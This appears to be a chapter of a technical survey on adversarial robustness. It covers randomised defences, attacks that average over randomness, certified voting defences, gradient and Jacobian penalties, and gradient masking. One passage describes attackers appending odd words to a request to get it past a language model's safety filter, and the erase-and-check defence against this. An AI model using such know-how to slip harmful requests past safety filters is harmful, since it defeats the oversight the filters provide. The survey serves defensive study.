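The justification came from game theory. In many games, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it, so the best strategy is to choose at random. However, this helps a classifier only if the masks have different weaknesses. Dhillon and colleagues also left ordinary dropout on at test time and found no gain in robustness. They suspected that training with dropout makes all the thinned networks compute much the same function. If so, hiding which one is in use hardly hinders an attacker.

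*Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reported a better result for dropout at test time. The method applies dropout to one layer near the output, at the highest rate that keeps the loss of accuracy within a set limit. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, from 100% to 43.33%. With pruning, the attack's success rate was 77.78% at about the same ordinary accuracy of 76% to 77%. On MNIST, defensive dropout reduced the success rate from 100% to 13.89%.

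They attributed the improvement to the larger variance of the gradients, which makes the attacker's search harder. This effect is called gradient masking. The attack took 100 steps per search, using gradients from randomly sampled sub-networks, so when it failed, a harmful change of similar size may still have existed.

In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) deleted most of each input image. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can often recognise an image from a small sample of them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.9% with complete images and 81.1% with 90% of the values removed in both training and testing. Varying the drop rate during training raised accuracy on these reduced images to 83.0%. On German traffic signs, accuracy fell by only about four points.

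In preliminary tests, heavier deletion made the networks more robust, both to attacks that changed 3% of the pixels by any amount and to attacks that changed every pixel slightly. However, the attack averaged its gradients over only ten masks per step. At a 90% drop rate, all ten masks delete any given input value 35% of the time, so each step had no gradient information about roughly a third of the image. Some of the best results also relied on rejecting images the network was uncertain about, and the attack did not target that rule.

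Hosseini and colleagues also found that the input gradient was often largest at deleted pixels, which had contributed nothing to the answer. A large gradient therefore doesn't show that the network relied on that input.

### Attacks that average over the randomness

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested several randomised defences with adaptive attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. If $m$ is the random choice, the attacker can maximise the average loss, whose gradient is the average of the individual gradients:

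$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_m\big[L(x,y;m)\big] = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\nabla_x L(x,y;m)\big].$$

A modest number of samples per step gives a usable estimate. They called this expectation over transformation.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed a defence that randomly resized and padded each photograph before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Under the strongest attack they tried, the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had initially got right. An attack that averaged over many random choices reduced this to 0.0%, with changes of about 8 brightness levels, even when it had to fool the network ten times out of ten to count as successful. Another group of defences included one that dropped random pixels and rebuilt them from the rest. The strongest defence in that group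 fell from over 60% accuracy to 0%.

The same study reported 0% for stochastic activation pruning, but that test contained a mistake. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the original method averages the network's output over several random prunings, and that Carlini's version left this step out. He doubled the number of draws to restore ordinary accuracy to about 83%. In the layer of 100 equal units, doubling the draws would keep about 87 units instead of 63, so the attack faced a weaker defence.

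Against the correct version of the defence, the attack produced the intended wrong label less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps. However, 70% of the adversarial examples made for the unpruned network worked against the pruned one, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. When Dhillon and Carlini then ran the pruned network forwards but took the gradients from the unpruned one, accuracy fell to 0.1%. The original conclusion was right, but the attack first offered as evidence for it did not work on that version.

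Adaptive attacks defeated all three randomised input defences examined in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018). Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence with an enormous number of possible random choices is not necessarily much harder to attack, because a change that works against a moderate number of them often works against the rest. They suggest first fixing the randomness and checking that the attack succeeds, since an attack that fails even then is probably faulty.

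Averaging over masks works for an attacker because a randomised classifier is only useful if it classifies ordinary inputs correctly under nearly all masks. Its behaviour therefore has to stay close to its average, which is a deterministic function that the attacker can target. For a linear score with input dropout, that average is the score without dropout, so the attacker's best shift is still $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ and the masks only add random variation to the score.

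In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made three randomised defences predictable by reusing the same random numbers for every image. Two of them kept essentially all their measured robustness. The third adds noise to an image and cleans it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but alternating between three fixed patterns recovered all of the lost accuracy. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection came from the cleaning. The recovery may also mean that the attack was weak against even a few patterns, since an attacker who knew all three could average over them.

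Randomness also lets an attacker succeed by resubmitting the same image, whereas a network with fixed masks classifies it the same way every time. If a random network misclassifies an altered image on 5% of attempts, an attacker who submits it 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Voting over deleted copies

The averaging that defeated these defences is also the basis of a robustness proof that does not rely on secrecy. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) trained a network to classify images from which all but $k$ of the $d$ pixels were missing. To classify a new image, they made many copies, each keeping a random set of $k$ pixels, and chose the class the network predicted most often.

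Suppose an attacker alters $\rho$ pixels by any amount. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose the pixels in a copy, and $\binom{d-\rho}{k}$ of them avoid every altered pixel. The chance that a copy contains at least one altered pixel is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

A copy without altered pixels is identical to the corresponding copy of the original image, so it gets the same vote. The other copies make up a share $\Delta$ of the total, so no class can gain or lose more than that share of the votes. A class with more than $0.5+\Delta$ of the votes therefore keeps its majority. For MNIST, with $d=784$, $k=45$ and $\rho=8$, $\Delta$ is about 0.378, so a class with more than 87.8% of the votes keeps its majority when eight pixels are altered.

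The proof holds for any network, even if the attacker knows its weights and the whole procedure. In practice, the network must get the right answer from most small random samples of the input, which is a strict way of requiring that it not depend on any few inputs. Like training with dropout, the method therefore suits inputs whose evidence is spread out, such as images.

Levine and Feizi report the following results. The median certificate is the number of pixels that can be altered arbitrarily in at least half of the test images with a guarantee that the classification will not change. Misclassified images count as failures.

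| Images | Pixels kept | Ordinary accuracy | Unprotected network | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.72% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.25% | 93.02% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.00% | 76.15% | 16 pixels |

Keeping more pixels improves accuracy but makes each copy more likely to contain an altered pixel. On MNIST, keeping 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.75% and halved the median certificate to 4. Deleting pixels lowers accuracy slightly on digits, but by about 15 percentage points on both photograph collections.

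The certificate also covers only 8 altered pixels, while an existing attack needed a median of 9 to fool an unprotected MNIST network. The same attack needed 31 against the voting classifier, but it doesn't use gradients and was tested on only 275 images, so a better attack might need fewer.

Ordinary input dropout replaces a missing pixel with zero, which often means black. Levine and Feizi stored each brightness $s$ as the pair $(s, 1-s)$ and each missing pixel as $(0,0)$, so the network could tell missing pixels from black ones. A rival method that filled the gaps with random values achieved a median certificate of only 4 pixels on MNIST. Heavy masking during training did not prevent overfitting. With 75 pixels kept per copy, the CIFAR-10 network classified 99.33% of its masked training images correctly but only 74.08% of the masked test images, even though it probably never saw the same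 masked copy twice.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, which inspired the ablation method, adds Gaussian noise to every input instead of deleting most of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for it. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and one class gets a share $p$ of the votes. Among all classifiers that give this share, the one most vulnerable to a change $\delta$ is linear, with its boundary at right angles to $\delta$. After the change, the class's share in that worst case is

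$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share stays above one half as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and 90% of the votes, the guaranteed radius is 0.64 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

This proof is consistent with the earlier result that adding noise in training did almost nothing against the one-step attack on MNIST, because smoothing gives guarantees only against much smaller changes. The attack shifted each of 784 pixels by 0.25, a Euclidean length of 7. With 99% of the votes going to one class, a guarantee against a change that large would require noise with a standard deviation of 3, which would hide the digit.

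On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they certified only 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 input values, a radius of 0.5 allows each value to shift by only a third of one brightness level.

Ablation and smoothing protect against quite different changes. Switching sixteen colour pixels from black to white is a change of Euclidean length 6.9, far outside these radii, but ablation provably protects half of the ImageNet test images against it. Shifting every pixel by one brightness level is a change of length about 1.5, which smoothing can certify for some images. Ablation gives no guarantee against this shift, because every copy contains altered pixels.

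Neither method can count all the possible votes, so both estimate them from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, which took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies. Levine and Feizi used about 11,000 copies per certificate and allowed a 5% chance of error, but lowering this to 0.1% did not change their median certificates for MNIST and ImageNet.

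The guarantee applies to the ideal vote over all possible copies. A classifier that samples a few hundred may find the result too close to call and abstain, and an attacker can deliberately push an image towards such a tie. (Certificates based on a network's Lipschitz constant need no sampling.)

### Patches and words

Deleting scattered pixels gives no useful protection against a sticker. A sticker of 32 by 32 pixels covers only 2% of an ImageNet photograph, but a copy that keeps 1,000 random pixels has about a one-in-a-billion chance of missing it entirely. Keeping pixels that lie together solves this problem. If each copy shows one vertical strip, 20 pixels wide, that may wrap around the edge of the image, there are 224 possible strips, and the sticker can touch at most 51 of them. A class with more than 163 of the 224 votes therefore keeps its majority wherever the sticker is placed.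 This guarantee is certain because there are few enough copies to check them all. The loss of accuracy depends on how often a narrow strip is enough to recognise the object.

The voting argument also works for text, with words in place of pixels. If an attacker replaces three words of a 100-word message and each copy keeps ten words, $\Delta$ is 0.27, and a class needs more than 77% of the votes. But words are less redundant than neighbouring pixels. Deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and few requests to a language model still make sense after nine-tenths of their words are deleted.

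Attackers of language models often add text instead of replacing it, for example by appending a string of odd words to get a harmful request past a safety filter. Erase-and-check, a method from 2023, deletes words from the end one at a time and runs the filter on the full request and each shortened version. If the attacker appended at most 20 words, one of the first 21 versions is the original request. If the filter catches the original, the method therefore also catches the altered request, whatever the added words are.

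This guarantee needs no vote, but it makes false alarms more likely. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would flag about 19% of harmless requests if it ran 21 independent checks on each. The real figure should be lower, because the shortened versions resemble each other and the filter's mistakes overlap. The method also depends on knowing where the added words are. If an attacker scatters 20 words through a 100-word request, there are about $3\times10^{22}$ ways to choose which 20 to delete, too many to check.

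## Penalising the input gradient, 2014 onwards

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried a gradient penalty as a defence more than twenty years after such penalties were introduced. They had first tried an autoencoder that turned adversarial digit images back into the originals before classification. It repaired at least 90% of the errors. But an attacker can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one longer network, and attacks on the combination needed only about half as much distortion as attacks on the classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the whole network had to be trained to be insensitive to its input.

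The obvious approach was to apply the contractive autoencoder's penalty to the Jacobian of the whole network, but this was considered to require too much computation, so each layer's Jacobian was penalised separately. By the chain rule, the network's Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so keeping every factor small keeps the product small. This is stricter than necessary, because a layer's output can change sharply in some directions without harm if the next layer is insensitive to those directions.

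On MNIST, the penalty raised the distortion an attacker needed by 8% to 27%, depending on the network, and the ordinary error by up to half a percentage point. The attack had no limit on distortion and still succeeded on every image. Adding Gaussian noise during training did nearly as well as the penalty. For one network, the average distortion was 0.087 with neither method, 0.099 with noise in every layer and 0.102 with the penalty.

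### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

The case for penalising the gradient became stronger once researchers connected it to adversarial training. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

The most harmful change follows the gradient as closely as its size limit allows, which gives the general rule for an attack limited in the $L_p$ norm:

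$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Goodfellow's adversarial training averages the loss on the original and the altered image. Substituting the formula above turns that average into

$$\tfrac12 L(x) + \tfrac12 L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q.$$

For small input changes, training on one-step attacks amounts to an L1 penalty on the gradient. Double backpropagation corresponds to training on attacks of limited Euclidean length, except that it squares the gradient norm. Training with random noise differs from both because the noise's first-order effects average to zero, which leaves Bishop's much smaller term in $\sigma^2$.

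Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the correspondence on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with L1 and L2 gradient penalties and with several kinds of adversarial training, which all gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Vulnerability closely followed the average gradient norm regardless of training method. The choice between L1 and L2 made hardly any difference because the two norms were nearly proportional in these networks. The attacks shifted each pixel by at most 0.5% of the brightness range, little more than one of the 255 levels, and a first-order approximation should work best for changes that small.

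### Where the approximation breaks

The three-word spam filter shows how quickly the approximation can become inaccurate as changes to the input grow. For the email that contains each word once, the lopsided filter's loss gradient has an L1 norm of 0.285. If a spammer lowers each count by 0.05, the predicted rise in loss is 0.014 and the actual rise is 0.016. At 0.5 per count, the predicted rise is 0.14 but the actual rise is 0.64. The gap widens because the loss gets steeper as the score falls, even though the score is linear. In a deep network, the slope of the score changes as well.

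Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, put the missing part into a single term. They used a loss $\ell(x)$ equal to the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, so that it is negative when the model is right. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the most by which $\ell$ can exceed its linear approximation after a change of size up to $\varepsilon$. No such change can cause an error if

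$$-\ell(x) > \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_q + \omega(\varepsilon).$$

For the linear filter, $\omega$ is zero and the condition becomes $3 > 6\varepsilon$, which gives the exact limit of 0.5 per count. Nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for a deep network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling. The condition therefore requires a large margin and a gradient that changes little nearby, as well as a small gradient.

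Curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, can shorten the distance to an error considerably. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximated the loss by a quadratic. If the loss must rise by $c$ to cause an error, the gradient has length $g$ and the greatest curvature is $\nu$, the shortest harmful change has a length of at least

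$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

With $c=g=1$, this distance is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when $\nu=4$ and 0.33 when $\nu=12$. The slope at the starting point is the same in all three cases, so a penalty on that slope would also be the same.

### Larger images, steeper losses

Goodfellow calculated that, for a linear score with weights of a fixed size, the damage from an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $n$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this for neural networks. Training normally starts with random weights whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so that a unit's output does not grow with the number of its inputs. The L1 norm of $n$ such weights, and therefore the damage, is proportional to $n/\sqrt n$, or $\sqrt n$. They proved that the same growth holds at the start of training for most feed-forward networks built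 from ReLU units, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

To test whether the gradient's growth with image size persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt n$, and so to the length of a side. The larger images contained no new information, and a network could have averaged the copies of each pixel and been no more vulnerable than before, so the extra sensitivity came from the networks and their training. Strong adversarial training removed most of the dependence on image size, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the dependence disappeared.

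In the same experiments, average gradient norms were much higher on test images than on training images, and the gap widened as training went on. This is a problem for any penalty that acts on the training examples, because a network can learn to be flat around those examples while remaining steep around new ones.

### Loss gradients and Jacobians

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used double backpropagation to defend against adversarial examples, with the standard loss, the negative log probability of the correct class. On images of digits, house numbers and letters, the penalised networks withstood adversarial examples designed for other networks, and did better than adversarially trained networks when the changes to the images were large. The penalty slightly more than doubled the time per training step,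 while adversarial training roughly tripled it.

The advantage did not extend to attacks that used the penalised network's own gradients. Even a one-step attack fooled it, and the resulting images fooled all the other networks too. Some of these mistakes were more understandable, because the altered digits also looked like the attacker's target to people. In a study with 11 participants, they chose the target as the most likely answer for 16.4% of the images designed to fool the penalised network and 2.0% of those designed to fool an ordinary one. However, the sample was small, and the attack in that test could change up to a quarter of the image.

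As with squared error, the gradient of this loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, however steep the class scores are. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, therefore penalised the Jacobian $J$ of the scores themselves, using its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To first order, the shortest change that causes an error has a length of at least

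$$\frac{\min_{k\ne k^*}\,|z_{k^*}-z_k|}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F},$$

where $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $k^*$ is the correct class. They trained each network normally and added the penalty in a further phase of training, which gave better accuracy than using it from the start.

Jakubovitz and Giryes measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. On CIFAR-10, their Jacobian penalty raised the average change DeepFool needed from 1.2% of the image's Euclidean length to 3.4%, while ordinary accuracy stayed near 89%. A loss-gradient penalty raised it to 1.4%. Adversarial training left it at 1.2%, so the version tested was probably a weak comparison. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty did worse than the loss-gradient penalty against an attack that changed one pixel at a time. Jakubovitz and Giryes attributed this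 to the norm, since their penalty limits sensitivity to changes in Euclidean length and the attack measures change by the number of pixels altered.

Computing the exact Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoided this by drawing a random vector $v$ of length 1, with one entry per class, and differentiating the single number $v\cdot z$. Products of two different entries of $v$ average to zero, and each squared entry averages to $1/C$ for $C$ classes. Hence

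$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\|\nabla_x (v\cdot z)\|_2^2\big].$$

One random vector per image was enough in practice, because the errors largely cancel over a batch. Training took about 1.3 times as long as normal for a small digit-recognition network and twice as long for a larger one. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had used the same shortcut to improve ordinary accuracy and found no loss compared with the full calculation.

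Hoffman and colleagues also measured how much other training methods reduce the Jacobian, in networks trained on all the MNIST digits.

| Training | Test accuracy | Frobenius norm of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |

Dropout lowered sensitivity by about a third, far less than weight decay did. The norms don't account for margin size, so they don't directly measure robustness, but they fit the finding that dropout gives little protection against small coordinated changes.

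The Jacobian penalty protected networks better than adversarial training against a multi-step attack of up to 32 brightness levels. The comparison was uneven, because the adversarial training had used one-step changes of at most 0.01, or under 3 levels. The penalty helped little when the test data came from a different source. Accuracy on the USPS digits, which none of the networks had trained on, was 80.4% without regularisation, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty and 83.3% with weight decay.

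### The special risk of gradient masking

Gradient-based attacks use the input gradient, which these methods shrink. Multiplying the lopsided spam filter's weights and threshold by 100 flattened its loss without changing any classification. Even doubling them cuts the L1 norm of the loss gradient at the spam email from 0.285 to 0.030. Training could therefore reduce a loss-gradient penalty almost to zero by making the model more confident.

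Misclassified examples discourage a network from lowering the gradient penalty by becoming more confident, since extra confidence makes the loss steeper on those examples. But a large network may classify all its training images correctly, and then there is little to discourage it. A Jacobian penalty prevents this, because doubling the weights doubles the Jacobian. However, the network can still lower that penalty by shrinking its weights. Dividing them all by 100 shrinks the Jacobian and the margin together, which protects nothing. Only the ordinary loss discourages this, because it rewards a large margin.

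Ross and Doshi-Velez found the problem in another defence, defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. On digits and letters, the gradient of its loss was often so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The one-step attack then returned the original image, which the network classified correctly. Adversarial examples from other networks fooled the distilled network at least as easily as they fooled an undefended one.

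Weak attacks also overstate robustness when the loss is strongly curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 4 brightness levels. Its accuracy was 38.0% under the one-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The single step misses most of the harmful changes in the first network because the gradient's direction changes quickly as the input changes. If a defence is tested only with one-step attacks, its whole apparent gain may come from this effect.

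### Measuring the loss a short distance away

Finlay and Oberman replaced the second backward pass of double backpropagation with a direct measurement. They computed the gradient, took the direction $d$ in which it points, moved the image a short distance $h$ that way and recorded how much the loss rose:

$$\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2.$$

Training treats $d$ as fixed, so two ordinary backward passes are enough. The measured rise also includes some curvature, which an exact gradient would leave out. This approximation error is useful because it makes the penalty discourage rapid changes in slope too.

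With this version they trained an ImageNet network in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without the penalty. A CIFAR-10 network took 5 hours, compared with 12 for adversarial training. To guard against gradient masking, they attacked 1,000 images with projected gradient descent and three other attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. Projected gradient descent found the smallest change for most images, but another attack did better on a significant minority, so using projected gradient descent alone would have overstated robustness.

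On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the strongest L1 penalty had a robust accuracy of 81.5% against attacks of 2 brightness levels, close to the 83.2% of a network adversarially trained for that attack size. Against attacks of 8 levels, the figures were 41.3% and 54.0%. Finlay and Oberman describe the gap as about 5%, but in their results it is 12.7 points for the larger attack. The penalised network made fewer mistakes on unaltered images, 9.0% against 16.3%. Its robustness was much weaker on ImageNet, where the correct class was among the network's top five answers for only 4% of the images under attacks of 8 levels.

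Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature itself. Their method compares the gradient at an image with the gradient a short distance $h$ away:

$$\frac{1}{h^2}\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

The curvature penalty uses directions $z$ of high curvature. Averaging over random directions would penalise all curvature equally, but only a few directions are strongly curved, and each one tested requires another backward pass. The penalty raised a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 0.0% to 36.3% against a 20-step projected gradient descent attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. Adversarial training reached 43.7%. In a wider network, the penalty reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%.

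They took this as evidence that adversarial training works largely by straightening the loss. This is compatible with Goodfellow's view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, though the two claims seem to conflict. An image is protected when the slope of the loss is small and stays small over the whole region the attacker can reach. A straight loss is still easy to attack if it is steep, and a loss that is flat at one point is no safer if it curves sharply.

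*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) penalised both parts. It searches within the permitted region for the change $\delta$ at which the linear approximation is worst, and minimises

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big| + \mu\,\big|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big|.$$

The $\lambda$ term keeps the loss close to linear, and the $\mu$ term keeps it from rising steeply along that line. The search makes the method resemble adversarial training, but it needs far fewer steps because a more linear loss is easier to search.

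### Penalising a change in the answer

Virtual adversarial training, by Miyato and colleagues, compares the model's class probabilities at two nearby points instead of using a gradient of the loss. It adds the penalty

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. No correct label appears in it, so the method also works on unlabelled examples. It needs extra passes to find the harmful direction.

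For a model with two classes and score $s$, a second-order expansion shows what the penalty does when $\varepsilon$ is a small Euclidean length:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} D \approx \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x s\|_2^2.$$

This is a gradient penalty scaled by the model's uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, a factor that also appears in the implicit penalty of input dropout. It shrinks when the model is confident, so with a small $\varepsilon$ it has the same weakness as penalising the loss gradient.

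TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines a penalty of this kind with the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. It searches for $\delta$ with several gradient steps over the full range of changes the defence is meant to withstand. The penalty measures the actual change in the probabilities, so it does not rely on the expansion, but the search takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

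Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. Words are discrete and cannot be changed slightly, but a language model first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be. SMART, a fine-tuning method that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises the change in the model's answer when the embeddings move a short distance in the direction that changes the answer most. Its main purpose is to prevent overfitting when there is little fine-tuning data. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who swaps words, because replacing a word can move its embedding much further than the small shifts used in training.

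### Smooth activations and ImageNet

By the early 2020s, most researchers regarded plain gradient penalties as clearly inferior to adversarial training on large image collections. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, overturned that view with a penalty Drucker and Le Cun would have recognised. They minimised

$$0.8\,L(x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1,$$

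with $\varepsilon$ equal to 4 brightness levels and $\sigma$ a constant that accounts for the scaling of the images. The relative weight of the penalty is 1.5 times what the first-order formula gives for the loss after an attack of that size, so the network in effect trained for an attack of 6 levels.

The network was a Swin Transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, and it was already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It was tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. All the attacks were limited in the L-infinity norm.

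| Training | Unaltered images | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised network trained only on unaltered images and reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4 levels. Each batch took 1.85 seconds, about 63% of the 2.94 seconds for adversarial training with three attack steps and about two and a half times the 0.75 seconds for ordinary training.

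The gap grew from 0.4 points at 1 level to 4.5 points at 4 levels. Some of that growth may be because the adversarial training prepared the network for 4 levels, and training for 1 level might have given better results there. But the gap also widened in Finlay and Oberman's results, from 1.7 points to 12.7, even though they matched the adversarial training to each attack size. One would expect the gap to widen with attack size if the penalty controls the slope at the image and that slope becomes a poorer guide further away.

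Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the ImageNet result. AutoAttack includes attacks that need no gradients, and under a separate 100-step attack the network's accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the permitted change to the input grew. Masking would have been a concern if the attack had not become more effective with larger changes.

Earlier attempts had used almost the same formula, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attributed the difference in results mainly to the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with GeLU or SiLU, which are similar functions without ReLU's sharp corner. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack at 4 levels.

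| Activation | Gradient penalty, unaltered | Gradient penalty, attacked | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations improved adversarial training by one or two points and the gradient penalty by more than 23. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at its corner, so the network's input gradient can jump when the weights change slightly. Gradient descent on the penalty relies on small steps having predictable effects, which they may not have with ReLUs.

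A related problem can occur in a single unit. Suppose a ReLU has a weight of 20 and switches on 0.005 beyond a training example. Its slope at the example is exactly 0, so an exact gradient penalty does not act on it, even though its slope is 20 just past the point where it switches on. A SiLU with the same weight and position already has a slope of about 9 at the example. Finlay and Oberman's method would also miss the ReLU if it were the only unit, because a zero gradient gives no direction in which to move the image. But if other units give the loss a slight slope towards the point where the ReLU switches on, a measurement over a distance of 0.01 also detects the ReLU, with an average slope of 10. This may help explain why their ReLU networks did reasonably well on CIFAR-10. Smooth activations therefore don't seem necessary in general, but an exact penalty strong enough to rival adversarial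 training appears to need them.

The optimiser also mattered. The gradient norm changes enormously early in training, and performance collapsed even in smooth networks if the first steps were too large or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. This may explain some earlier failures.

### Which parts of the gradient to penalise

The direction of the gradient also differs between robust and ordinary networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that robust networks have their largest gradients along the edges of objects, while ordinary networks have theirs in flat areas. They then trained a network to align its gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising their size. This network reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4 levels, well below the norm penalty but far above the 0% of ordinary training.

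Another difference is in spatial frequency, or how rapidly a pattern varies across an image. Gu and Rigazio suspected in 2014 that adversarial changes are mostly fine-grained, because blurring the altered digits restored the right answer for more than half of them in one network. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measured the share of high frequencies in the input gradients of photograph classifiers, using a logarithmic scale of strength. This share averaged about 0.48 in standard models and 0.28 in robust ones.

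*Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* (2025) introduced Fourier gradient regularisation, which penalises only the high-frequency part of the input gradient. On CIFAR-10, it more than doubled a ResNet-18's accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks and left accuracy on unaltered images almost unchanged. Doubling can still be a small absolute gain, since ordinary networks often score close to zero under strong attacks.

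The method also has a limit when used alone. The squared L2 norm of the gradient is the sum of the squared norms of its low-frequency and high-frequency parts. If these were equal, removing the high frequencies completely would shorten the gradient by only 29%, and an attacker could use the remaining low frequencies by changing the image in broad, gradual patches. An attack restricted to low frequencies would show how much of the reported robustness depends on the attacker's use of fine detail.

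## Networks built with a bounded Lipschitz constant, 2017 onwards

A gradient penalty reduces a network's sensitivity at the training examples, but the network can remain highly sensitive at other inputs. From 2017, researchers built networks whose sensitivity has a known limit for every possible input. They derive the limit from the weights, so it holds for training images, new images and images altered by an attacker.

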